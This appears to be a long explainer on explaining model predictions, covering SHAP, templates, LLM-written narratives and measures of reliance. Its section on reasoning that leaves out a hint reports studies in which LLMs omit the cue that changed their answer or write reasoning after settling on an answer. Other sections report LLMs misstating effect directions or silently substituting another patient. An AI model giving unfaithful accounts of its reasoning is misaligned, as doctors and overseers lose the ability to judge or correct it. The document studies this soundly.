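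What counts as zero can also depend on how the builder happened to store the data. The invented model measures age in decades over 40. If the builder had used age in years, with a weight of 0.05 and a starting value of −4.0 instead of −2.0, every prediction would be the same. But the effect of age for this patient would be 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, the largest of the four. Age would then be described as the main evidence for the prediction, whereas in the earlier version the evidence in age was described as missing. The SHAP value for age is −0.25 in both versions.

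Many builders subtract the population average from each feature before fitting a model. For a model like this one, the effects would then equal the SHAP values, and exercise would become evidence for the high risk. Biran and McKeown's formulas work on any of these versions, and a reader of the finished text can't tell which one the builder used.

### The stock-buying experiment

Biran and McKeown tested their program on a model that uses 23 features, such as the price/earnings ratio and the returns over the past few days, to predict whether a share price will be higher or lower after ten business days. They used its predictions from 7 July 2016 for 487 large American companies, hid the companies' names, and recruited 33 people online who had no special experience of investing. Participants decided whether to buy or avoid each stock, and the two who made the most virtual money received a bonus.

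Each prediction came in four versions: alone, with a bar chart, with the text, or with both. The chart showed only the features that the program had selected using the narrative roles, the same selection it used for the text. The participants gave 1,948 answers in total.

| | Prediction only | Chart | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.1% | 32.17% |
| Of the stocks bought, share that rose | 56.57% | 63.16% | 64.57% | 68.09% |
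| Of the stocks that rose, share bought | 15.51% | 23.27% | 22.71% | 26.59% |
| Agreed with the model | 85.22% | 81.93% | 83.98% | 81.31% |
| Found the information helpful | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

Every kind of justification significantly increased the share of correct decisions. The text alone and the chart alone did not differ significantly in their effect. Adding the text to the chart significantly increased the share further, but adding the chart to the text did not.

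All four figures for correct decisions are well below 50%, so tossing a coin would have worked better. The table makes it possible to work out why. Let a be the share of correct decisions, q the share of bought stocks that rose, r the share of rising stocks that people bought, and p the share of all stocks that rose. People made two kinds of mistake, avoiding stocks that rose and buying stocks that didn't, so

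$$1-a = p(1-r) + pr\,\frac{1-q}{q} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p=\frac{1-a}{1-2r+r/q}$$

For the prediction-only version, this gives 0.7615 / 0.964, or 79%. The other three columns also give 79% because all four versions covered the same stocks. Somebody who bought every stock, ignoring the model, chart and text, would have been right 79% of the time. Even when participants saw both kinds of justification, 68% of the stocks they bought rose, which is worse than picking at random.

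The same figures show that people who saw only the prediction bought about 22% of the stocks, and people who saw both the text and the chart bought about 31%. When most stocks are rising, buying more of them increases the number of correct decisions even if the buyer picks at random. About 85% of the stocks that the prediction-only group avoided went up. If that group had bought nine more stocks in every hundred, chosen at random from those it had avoided, it would have been right about 30% of the time. So most of the improvement from 24% to 32% could have come from buying more stocks rather than choosing them better, and buying more would have lost money in a falling market.

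Comparing the chart alone with the chart plus text gives better evidence that the text helped. With the text, people bought only slightly more of the stocks (31%, up from 29%), which would explain only about one of the 3.5 percentage points gained. The rest of the gain suggests that the text helped people choose somewhat better. But 33 people gave about 59 answers each, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results.

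Biran and McKeown also took the fall in agreement with the model as a sign that justifications helped people notice when it was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If people bought 22% of the stocks and agreed with the model 85% of the time, the model can have predicted a rise for at most about 37% of the stocks they saw. But the paper reports that it predicted slightly more rises than falls.

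The findings about helpfulness and satisfaction don't depend on the market. People clearly preferred some justification to none, and liked the combination best.

### Text or chart?

The stock experiment found no significant difference between text and chart when each appeared alone. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied the question in medicine and tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its format. They tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, using QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors.

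The study compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method called Occlusion-1, which resets only one feature to a baseline value and records how much the prediction changes. For the invented patient, resetting the blood pressure to 120 would lower the risk from 60% to 23%, so Occlusion-1 would attribute 37 percentage points of the risk to blood pressure. The study used the values of a healthy 40-year-old of the patient's sex as the baseline.

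Every participant saw SHAP charts for two fictitious patients. For two others, half the participants saw Occlusion-1 charts and half saw the same numbers in sentences, for instance that difficulty swallowing had increased the risk by a certain percentage compared with no difficulty swallowing. All participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10.

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
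|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Both groups rated the text significantly above the SHAP chart, but neither rated the Occlusion-1 chart significantly above the SHAP chart. The public also rated the text above the Occlusion-1 chart, which had the same content, so for them the use of sentences seems to have mattered more than the simpler method. The medical students rated the text and the Occlusion-1 chart about equally. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart.

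The study included no text version of SHAP's explanations, because Rago and colleagues couldn't see how to describe SHAP's averaging over many combinations in sentences that were both readable and true to the method. It therefore can't show whether text would have helped SHAP as much. Every chart also came with a few lines explaining how to read it, so no group saw charts alone.

After each explanation, participants took a harder test in which they chose, from four options, the correct description of what the percentages meant. Only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only with Occlusion-1. Rago and colleagues say the task may have been too difficult, but the correct answer for Occlusion-1 largely repeated instructions the participants had just read.

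*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding LLM-written text to charts raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. As in the credit experiment, there was no clear evidence that participants actually understood more. People don't always prefer text. Rago and colleagues cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which laypeople preferred visual explanations but often misread them.

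### What templates leave out

A template usually describes one feature at a time, which is a problem when features overlap. Suppose the invented model had two blood pressure readings that always agreed, each with a weight of 0.2, instead of one reading with a weight of 0.4. The prediction would stay the same, but each reading would have an effect of 0.8, less than the 0.9 for smoking, so smoking would appear in the text as the main evidence. The stock model had many overlapping features, including momentum over 2, 5, 10 and 30 days. Biran and McKeown acknowledge the problem and suggest grouping related features. They also mention replacing them with mathematical combinations, which would suit the model better but would be hard to name.

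Single features can be hard to name too. Wikipedia has an article on "blood pressure", but it probably has no sentence whose subject is "neutralized 5 day returns", one of the stock features. Even experts can struggle with unfamiliar features. In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, Reiter (2019) describes showing explanations from a leaf-classifying program to a professor of ecology, who had difficulty with several because they relied on features that ecologists don't normally use to identify leaves.

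Describing features one at a time also hides interactions between them. If two drugs are dangerous only in combination, a text with a separate sentence for each will attribute part of the risk to each drug, and the doctor won't learn from it that stopping one is enough. Rago and colleagues' sample text about a 65-year-old smoker with a predicted cancer risk of 31.9% has a milder version of this problem. It lists five features that increased the risk, by 31, 29, 22, 18 and 11 percentage points, which add up to more than 110. Each number is correct, because removing any one of these factors would remove much of the effect of the others, but the text doesn't include a warning against adding them.

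Connecting words can introduce a different kind of error. Reiter gives the example of John, a 67-year-old who has smoked a pack a day for 50 years. A calculator estimates his chance of getting lung cancer within six years at 6%. The most accurate account of the calculation is a list of the inputs and the result, but people would probably prefer to read that John may get lung cancer because he smokes, even though nobody in his family has had it. The words "even though" wrongly imply that the calculator sorts the inputs into good and bad, when it combines them all at once. Reiter still considers the narrative the better explanation for most readers, and the loss of accuracy seems small as long as the text also makes the comparison clear.

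*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) identifies four properties of a good narrative: continuous structure, causes and effects, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. Biran and McKeown's connectives and paraphrases supply some of the structure and variety. Their program has no information about causes, because a weight only records a pattern in the data. According to the same 2026 paper, standard automatic measures of text quality can score empty, circular text as highly as a real explanation, so a program can't rely on them to check its own narratives.

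The loss of numbers is probably the most serious limit in medicine. With a cut-off of 0.58, blood pressures of 135 and 220 both count as "strong evidence" and can produce the same sentence. A small difference can also reverse the wording. The invented patient's age is "missing evidence" at 51 but "strong evidence" at 52, where its effect is 0.6, although the predicted risk rises by only about one percentage point.

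Biran's templates also leave out the patient's own values. If the hospital's software stored a blank exercise field as zero, the templates would produce a sentence saying that exercise would normally provide strong counter-evidence, but that this evidence is missing. A doctor would take this to mean that the patient doesn't exercise, when the field was actually blank. Reiter argues that explanations should warn readers about incomplete or unsuitable data, and notes that researchers had done little work on how to do this.

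Numbers can also help laypeople. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 non-experts charts explaining loan decisions, some made by biased models. Charts that explicitly stated each feature's contribution improved comprehension and made the bias easier to detect, though the effect on detection was small. People who understood a biased model better trusted it less. The studies tested charts rather than sentences, but the results suggest that vague wording could lead people to trust a biased model more than they should.

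A template can combine words and numbers. For the invented patient, it could read: "The blood pressure of 160 is the strongest reason for the high risk. With a pressure of 120 and everything else the same, the model would have predicted 23% instead of 60%."

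## What changes when a large language model writes the explanation?

A programmer who writes a template for blood pressure can test it on a few patients and be fairly sure what it will produce for the rest. A large language model (LLM) writes each explanation from scratch. It can group related features, leave out minor ones and adjust the wording for a cardiologist or a patient, all of which templates do badly. It can also get the direction of an effect wrong for one patient after describing it correctly for a hundred others.

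How easily a reader can catch such an error depends on the LLM's task.

| The LLM's task | Source of the reasons | What a reader can check the text against |
|---|---|---|
| Reword an explanation | A method such as SHAP | The SHAP values |
| Choose which method will answer a question | A method such as SHAP | The choice of method and patient |
| Make the prediction and explain it | The LLM itself | The LLM's answers when someone changes the input |

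### Rewording SHAP values

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses the LLM GPT-4o in two programs, a narrator and a grader. The narrator receives a line about what the model predicts and a list of the leading features, each with its value and SHAP value. Given a living area of 2,090 square feet and a SHAP value of 16,382.07, for example, it might write that the living space raises the predicted house price by about $16,400. For each new use, someone also writes a few sample explanations for the narrator to imitate.

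The grader compares the text with the SHAP values. A text counts as accurate if every value and direction in it is correct, and as complete if it gives the value and direction of every feature. The grader also scores how closely the style matches the samples, and ordinary code scores the length. If a text scores too low, the software can show the usual chart instead.

Without samples, the narrator's texts were all accurate and complete by the grader's count, but much too long. One hand-written sample made them shorter but cut the share of accurate texts to 82%. Adding three more samples that the grader had already approved raised the share to 95%, and Zytek and colleagues report this as the best setting. However, their separate results for nine sets of explanations in their two best settings average only about 80%, so the 95% probably leaves out some of the harder sets.

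In one of those sets, the grader accepted none of the texts. The samples for that set used phrases such as "the larger file size", but the grader had no averages for comparison. It would have the same problem with "the patient's blood pressure is high" if it received only the value 160 and the SHAP value +1.2. Supplying averages or normal ranges should fix this, and clinicians also want to see normal ranges.

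The grader's verdicts on accuracy matched human judgement for 96% of 50 test texts, and it caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones. These figures probably overstate how well it works, because the researchers had revised its instructions using the same 50 texts until agreement reached at least 95%. Before the revisions, it regularly missed errors in which a text reversed the direction of an effect but gave the correct numbers.

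### Stories that people find convincing

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced XAIStories in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 the SHAP values for a prediction and asked for a plausible, fluent story of up to eight sentences about why the model could have made it. They also told GPT-4 whether the prediction was correct, which a doctor wouldn't know when the prediction arrives.

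Sixty-six laypeople found the stories convincing in 93% of cases. They saw the features and the story but not the SHAP values, so they could judge only whether the story was plausible. Thirty-six data scientists, who did see the SHAP values, found the stories convincing in 78% of cases, and five objected that the stories contained unsupported assumptions. In one published sample, a rejected loan applicant lives in "their own house", although the data list the applicant as renting.

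XAIStories also explained mistakes by a program that classifies images. The program had labelled a photo of a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud in the photo changed its answer. When GPT-4 was given this counterfactual, it wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. Without it, GPT-4 guessed that the lighthouse's long shape might look like a missile. Eighty-two people compared such stories with explanations they had written themselves. They found the stories based on counterfactuals at least as convincing as their own 75% of the time, and the guesses 67% of the time. Telling GPT-4 what had changed the program's answer therefore made surprisingly little difference to how convincing its stories were.

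In another survey, Martens and colleagues tested understanding by asking 68 laypeople questions about loan decisions. The participants used a story for some applicants and a SHAP chart for others.

| Task | Story | SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 84% | 34% |
| Say how changing two features would affect the decision | 65% | 49% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 68% | 62% |
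| Make the same loan decision as the model | 44% | 44% |

The stories had a significant advantage on the summary and the feature changes. The 50-point gap on the summary probably overstates their value, because GPT-4's instructions were to end every story with a summary. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some of the story questions may have been easier. In Forrest and colleagues' credit experiment, people who read a table picked out the features in the applicant's favour better than people who read a text. Readers may get the gist more easily from text and find details more easily in a table.

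A convincing explanation can also do harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM-written explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often.

### Errors to look for

An LLM that rewords SHAP values can make several kinds of error, and each could occur in a text about the invented patient.

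| Error | Example | Correct information |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "The blood pressure of 150 raised the risk" | The blood pressure is 160 |
| Wrong sign | "Being 50 raised the risk" | Age has a SHAP value of −0.25 |
| Wrong rank | "Smoking is the main reason, followed by blood pressure" | Smoking has +0.72 and blood pressure +1.20 |
| Omitted feature | The text covers only smoking, exercise and age | Blood pressure has the largest SHAP value |
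| Invented cause | "Stress at work has pushed up the blood pressure" | The model has no information about stress |

The sentence about age is probably the hardest for a doctor to catch, because it agrees with medical knowledge. The SHAP value is negative only because the patient is younger than average.

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured most of these errors in explanations of unfavourable predictions about 400 people. Each LLM had to explain the three features with the largest SHAP values.

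| LLM | Correct value | Correct sign | Correct rank | Leading features mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 97.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 94.3% |

These LLMs seldom left out a leading feature or misstated its value, but the two small ones reversed the direction of about a quarter of the features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 1.4%, so with three features in each text, up to about 4% of its explanations contained such an error. A hospital that runs a small LLM on its own computers to protect patients' privacy may therefore get less faithful explanations.

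Most sign errors presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable outcome. This was a particular problem for the third of students whose three leading features were all favourable. A flagged student can have only favourable leading features because SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average, not why it falls on one side of a cut-off. The researchers flagged any student with at least a 10% predicted risk of failing, so a student could be well below the average risk and still be flagged. The LLMs had to explain why the student was flagged, and two of them presented strengths as weaknesses. For example, students who had never failed a class were described as having "faced challenges in the past".

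The errors also affected some groups more than others. In the employee data, GPT-4o mini correctly stated the direction of the most important feature's effect for 70% of men but 37% of women. Changing the stated age or sex in the prompt hardly affected such errors. The gap arose because more women than men had one to five years' work experience, the value whose effect the LLM kept reversing.

### When the SHAP values look strange

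*How good is my story?* tested more directly what LLMs do with results that contradict common sense. The researchers reversed the signs of the SHAP values and the order of the features before giving them to four LLMs. In the altered data, scoring more goals could lower a football team's chance of an award, and failing more classes could raise a student's chance of passing. The LLMs gave 15% to 31% of the features, depending on the LLM, their original, sensible direction instead of the reversed one. With unaltered data, they got less than 4% of the directions wrong.

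These were LLMs from 2024, and newer ones may follow the data more closely. But an LLM that corrects strange results in this way would hide faults like the pneumonia model's handling of asthma.

Automatic checking removes many errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* started with 100 texts, 30 of which contained at least one error in value, sign or rank. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the texts using feedback from a checker, three contained errors. The same checker produced the final count, so any errors it overlooked are not included. When the researchers added an LLM that suggested ways to make the text flow better, the ranking of features became less accurate in four of the five datasets.

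A text can also mislead without any of the errors such a checker looks for. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* recommends connected narratives over plain lists of features. In its sample narrative about a borrower, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", and the borrower's age then pulls the assessment back. The signs and ranks are all correct, but SHAP values don't describe a sequence of events. The invented heart model adds four numbers, and their order makes no difference. A doctor who read a similar story about a patient might think the model had formed a first impression and then revised it.

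NEURON, the heart-failure system of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, makes checking harder still by mixing the SHAP values with clinical notes and medical knowledge.

### An LLM that never sees the results

An LLM can also help people find results instead of rewriting them. TalkToModel (Slack and colleagues, 2023) let users ask questions about a model in ordinary English. A specially trained language model translated each question into a small formal language, and a program ran the matching explanation method. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) reports that the best version translated 76.8% of questions correctly.

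Barbu and colleagues describe a newer system, the Explainability Assistant, which uses a general-purpose LLM without special training. Their version explains a heart-disease model trained on hospital records from Cleveland. A user might ask what the model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most.

1. The LLM receives the question, part of the earlier conversation and descriptions of 20 available functions.
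2. It returns the names of two functions, one for the prediction and one for the SHAP values, each with the patient number 42. It also writes a sentence about what it is going to do.
3. The system's own server runs the functions on the patient's record.
4. Fixed templates display the results, which never go back to the LLM.

The LLM can't reverse a sign, change a number or add a cause to the results, because it doesn't write that part of the answer. The patient's record and SHAP values also stay on the system's server, but anything the user types into the question goes to the company that runs the LLM.

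The LLM can still choose the wrong function or the wrong patient. Barbu and colleagues tested six LLMs on 343 requests, including some that the system should have declined or queried. The best handled 90% correctly and the worst 72%. When a request didn't specify a patient, two of the LLMs sometimes filled in patient 0 or 1 without notifying the user, who would then get a faithful explanation of another patient's prediction. A careful user could notice the error because the screen lists the functions that ran, but a busy doctor might miss it.

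This design gives up much of what LLMs are good at. A doctor who sees a surprising result can't ask the LLM whether that number is unusual, because the LLM never received it. The LLM also can't combine two results into one answer, or detect that it chose the wrong function and try again. One user complained that asking for the single most important factor produced ranked tables. The results also have the weaknesses of any fixed template, such as units that doctors in another country don't use.

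### The assistant compared with a dashboard

Barbu and colleagues compared the assistant with a dashboard of interactive charts that offered the same model and explanation methods. Five people with healthcare backgrounds, including a radiotherapist and a final-year medical student, answered six questions with each tool.

The clearest difference came when participants had to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five got this right with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, while the assistant showed only the one for that patient. The LLM helped by selecting the right result rather than by wording it well, so a dashboard with a clearer layout might do as well.

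The participants typically rated the assistant two points higher out of five for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding. They rated the two tools about equally for trust and for whether they would use them again. One participant named Gemini, the LLM behind the conversation, as the model that had predicted heart disease. This confusion is serious because Gemini's reputation has no bearing on whether the heart-disease model is accurate. All three participants who gave interviews wanted the two tools combined.

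With only five people, one person's answers could change any of these results. The researchers had recruited ten but excluded half because their questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other dishonesty to get the payment. Nobody supervised the remaining five either, and the questions for the two tools were similar but not identical. The study is useful for finding design problems, such as the confusion over Gemini, but it can't show which tool is better.

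### When the LLM explains its own prediction

When an LLM makes the prediction itself, T-FIX can show whether its reasons match those of experts. The most direct way to check whether those reasons affected the answer is to change the input. Suppose an LLM calls the invented patient high-risk because of blood pressure and smoking. If it calls an otherwise identical 45-year-old low-risk, age affected the answer and the explanation left it out.

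Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 LLMs on seven datasets, including ones on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas.

1. An LLM reads a description of a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find another patient in the data who differs in at most two features.
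3. Five other LLMs guess what the first LLM will predict for this second patient. They guess once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare the guesses with what the first LLM actually predicts.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

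For example, if the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%.

The explanations of all 18 LLMs helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Explanations of the same answer by a different LLM helped less, even when that LLM was stronger. This suggests that an LLM's explanation of its own answer contains some information about how it reached that answer, and is not just a good guess from the patient's details. But even the best explanations achieved only about a third of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues also used LLMs as the readers, so doctors might learn either more or less from the explanations.

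Some explanations misled readers. In about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger LLMs and up to 15% for the smallest, all five readers guessed wrong after seeing the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle can't have decided both answers, and the explanation didn't mention gender, the factor that had changed.

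In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The results therefore don't show that LLMs mainly leave out embarrassing reasons such as sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the LLMs mostly had trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most.

### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

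Many current LLMs write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can look like a record of how they reached the answer. Researchers test whether it is one by adding a hint to the prompt. In a medical version, the hint could be a line in the invented patient's record that says "the consultant thinks this patient is low-risk". If the LLM's answer then changes from high-risk to low-risk, the hint caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

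Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 LLMs with 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The hints included a user's opinion, information hidden in the question's formatting data, and clues about how a grader would score the answer. The test measures how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint in cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Young, earlier research on two LLMs from early 2025 found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in only 39% of such cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only 25%. Young concluded that the rate depends on the LLM's design, its training and the kind of hint, so neither figure can be assumed to apply to another LLM.

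Mayne and colleagues' results are more encouraging than these rates, but the two tests measure different things. Mayne and colleagues varied ordinary features, such as age or type of chest pain, which belong in a medical explanation. Hint tests plant a cue that a good answer shouldn't depend on. An LLM's reasons may therefore be fairly informative about how a patient's symptoms affected its answer, and much less so about the effect of a leading remark in a referral letter. Hint tests also can't measure anything in an LLM that ignores hints altogether, and Mayne and colleagues object that the tests rely on weaknesses that will disappear as LLMs improve.

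Some LLMs produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. A doctor usually sees only the answer, which may leave out an influence that the working text mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts, following earlier evidence that LLMs acknowledge hints at different rates in each.

An LLM's fluent explanation can omit the deciding factor because nothing forces the words to describe the computation that produced them. Training rewards correct answers and text that people approve of, and an explanation based on blood pressure and smoking can satisfy both without mentioning the consultant's remark. The written reasoning may also come too late to affect the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites 2026 research, under the name "Reasoning Theater", that examined activity inside LLMs and found that some settled on an answer early but kept writing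 out reasoning.

However, the steps an LLM writes can be part of how it reaches the answer. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it may need written intermediate results to finish a long calculation. Even then, the text can leave out a hint that changed the answer.

### When the steps help anyway

A reader can sometimes check an answer from the LLM's steps without knowing whether those steps are faithful. Suppose a doctor gives an LLM the formula of the invented model and asks for the patient's risk. The LLM writes −2.0 + 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.4 and converts this to 60%. Anyone can check this arithmetic, and if it is right, the answer is right, however the LLM arrived at it. If the LLM had used zero hours of exercise instead of two, the −0.6 would be missing and the reader could see the mistake.

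The same applies to a statement that the doctor can look up, such as a reading in the patient's record or a recommendation in a guideline. In these cases, the text serves as a justification, and the doctor can judge the evidence directly. This takes time, and it works only if the doctor checks the evidence instead of assuming that a detailed answer is a careful one.

Checking the steps of an explanation is much less useful when the steps don't establish the answer. An LLM might write that a patient has high blood pressure, smokes and exercises little, and therefore has a 60% risk. The doctor can confirm all three facts, but they would support a figure of 40% just as well.

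## How can one tell whether an explanation helped?

A hospital could explain the invented patient's 60% risk to doctors with a SHAP chart, an if-then rule or a paragraph written by an LLM. To choose between them, the hospital has to decide what counts as help. Researchers mostly use six measures.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Readers rate how clear, complete or useful the explanation is | Whether they understood it, and whether it is faithful |
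| Trust | Readers rate how willing they are to depend on the system | Whether the system deserves it |
| Comprehension | Readers predict the model's output for new cases, or answer questions about it | Whether they can tell when the model is wrong |
| Acceptance of advice | Researchers record how often, or how far, people move towards the advice | Whether the advice was right |
| Decision accuracy | Researchers compare final decisions with the correct answers | Whether people judged the advice or just followed it |
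| Appropriate reliance | Researchers count separately how often people follow right advice and override wrong advice | How much harm each mistake would do |

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A doctor may distrust a system but have to rely on it, or trust it highly just because it usually agrees with them.

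Researchers need to test comprehension, because people can misjudge their own understanding, as members of the public did in the cancer-risk study by Rago and colleagues. They also need to choose the test cases carefully. The invented model classifies 106 of the hospital's 980 patients as high-risk, so a reader who always guessed "not high-risk" would predict its output correctly 89% of the time without understanding it. Researchers can account for this by using equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients, or by also giving the test to people who saw no explanation.

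### How far did the advice move the decision?

When a decision is a number, researchers often measure acceptance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation, the software recommends 6, and the surgeon then orders 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75, so the surgeon moved three quarters of the way towards the advice. The weight is 0 if the surgeon ignores the advice and 1 if the surgeon adopts it.

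If the patient needed 6 units, the advice cut the surgeon's error from 4 units to 1. If the patient needed 2, the advice raised it from 0 to 3. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. A more persuasive explanation that raised the weight to 1 would improve the first decision and worsen the second.

The formula also has practical problems. It has no value when the initial decision equals the advice, because it would divide by zero. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, in which clinicians estimated patients' chances of surviving two weeks, left such cases out. It therefore couldn't count any effect of the advice on clinicians who already agreed with it, such as making them more certain. The formula can also give large values when the initial decision and the advice differ only slightly. A surgeon who starts at 5 units, reads a recommendation of 6 and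 orders 7 has a weight of 2. The trial capped values above 1 at 1, which makes going past the advice look the same as adopting it.

### Sixty-three clinicians and their blood orders

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each fictional patient, saw the software's recommendation, and decided again. The recommendation appeared alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. Each format was used for six patients, and the order of the formats varied.

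| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Weight of advice, emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Weight of advice, surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Trust score, medical departments | 26.38 | 28.92 | 30.54 |
| Trust score, emergency departments | 24.50 | 29.29 | 31.36 |
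| Trust score, surgical departments | 25.05 | 28.95 | 30.90 |
| Usability, all clinicians (0–100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Overall, clinicians accepted more of the advice when it came with a clinical interpretation than in either of the other formats. Trust, satisfaction and usability also rose, and all three correlated with acceptance. But the results from the surgical departments show that a trust score can't replace a measure of behaviour. Trust among surgical clinicians rose by almost six points, about as much as in the other departments, but their weight of advice didn't change significantly. There may have been too few surgical clinicians to detect a modest increase.

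The usability score partly measures whether people like a system. Clinicians' agreement that the system was unnecessarily complex hardly changed between formats (1.97, 1.97 and 1.94 out of 5), but their wish to use it frequently rose from 2.97 to 4.08.

The study could not show whether the clinicians made better decisions, because none of its outcomes compared the blood they ordered with what the patient needed. If the software was usually better than the clinicians' first estimates, the higher acceptance was probably good for patients. To test decision quality, researchers would need to know the right amount of blood for each patient and include some bad advice, such as 6 units for a patient who needs 2. They could then see whether the clinical interpretation made clinicians accept the bad advice as well.

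The study also does not show what the SHAP values contributed to the third format, because the clinical interpretation never appeared without them. The interpretation might have done just as well alone.

### Accuracy can rise without better judgement

Measuring decision accuracy seems to solve the problem, but people can become more accurate just by agreeing with a good model more often. Suppose a decision has two options, the advice is right for a share p of cases, and an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often by the same amount d. Their accuracy then changes by

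$$p\,d - (1-p)\,d = (2p-1)\,d$$

If an explanation leads people to follow a model ten percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by five points when the model is right 75% of the time and falls by two points when it is right 40% of the time. An explanation with no useful content could therefore pass a test of accuracy if it was persuasive and the model was good.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them AI advice that was right for 75% of the cars. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose by about three points, but Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice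 from wrong. Every group was less accurate than the 75% it would have reached by always following the advice.

Mishra and colleagues report this gain as an increase in "appropriate reliance", which they define as making the correct final decision, so their measure is the same as accuracy. The separate figures for right and wrong advice are more informative.

A stricter method records what people would have decided without the advice. It uses two measures that Raees and Papangelis found in about half of the 22 studies they reviewed. When the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer. When the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept their answer.

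Suppose some doctors initially disagree with the invented model about 40 patients. The model is right about 30 of them and the doctors about 10. After reading the explanations, the doctors switch to the model's answer for 24 of the 30, so their relative AI reliance is 80%. They keep their own answer for only 3 of the 10, so their relative self-reliance is 30%. They are now right about 27 of the 40 patients instead of 10, but they have given up seven correct judgements. The hospital would want to know about those seven patients, especially if the model had missed something dangerous. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, added both measures because the weight of advice alone could not show whether a change of mind was appropriate.

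These measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies included such a design, but it may not match a clinic where the risk score is already on the screen when the doctor opens the record. Writing down a diagnosis first may also make doctors defend it more. And 20 of the 22 studies tested novices rather than doctors.

### When the measures disagree

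In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured confidence and accuracy at each step of a decision. Twenty-seven people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either an explanation written by an LLM or an image highlighting the parts that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer after each of the last two steps.

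| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
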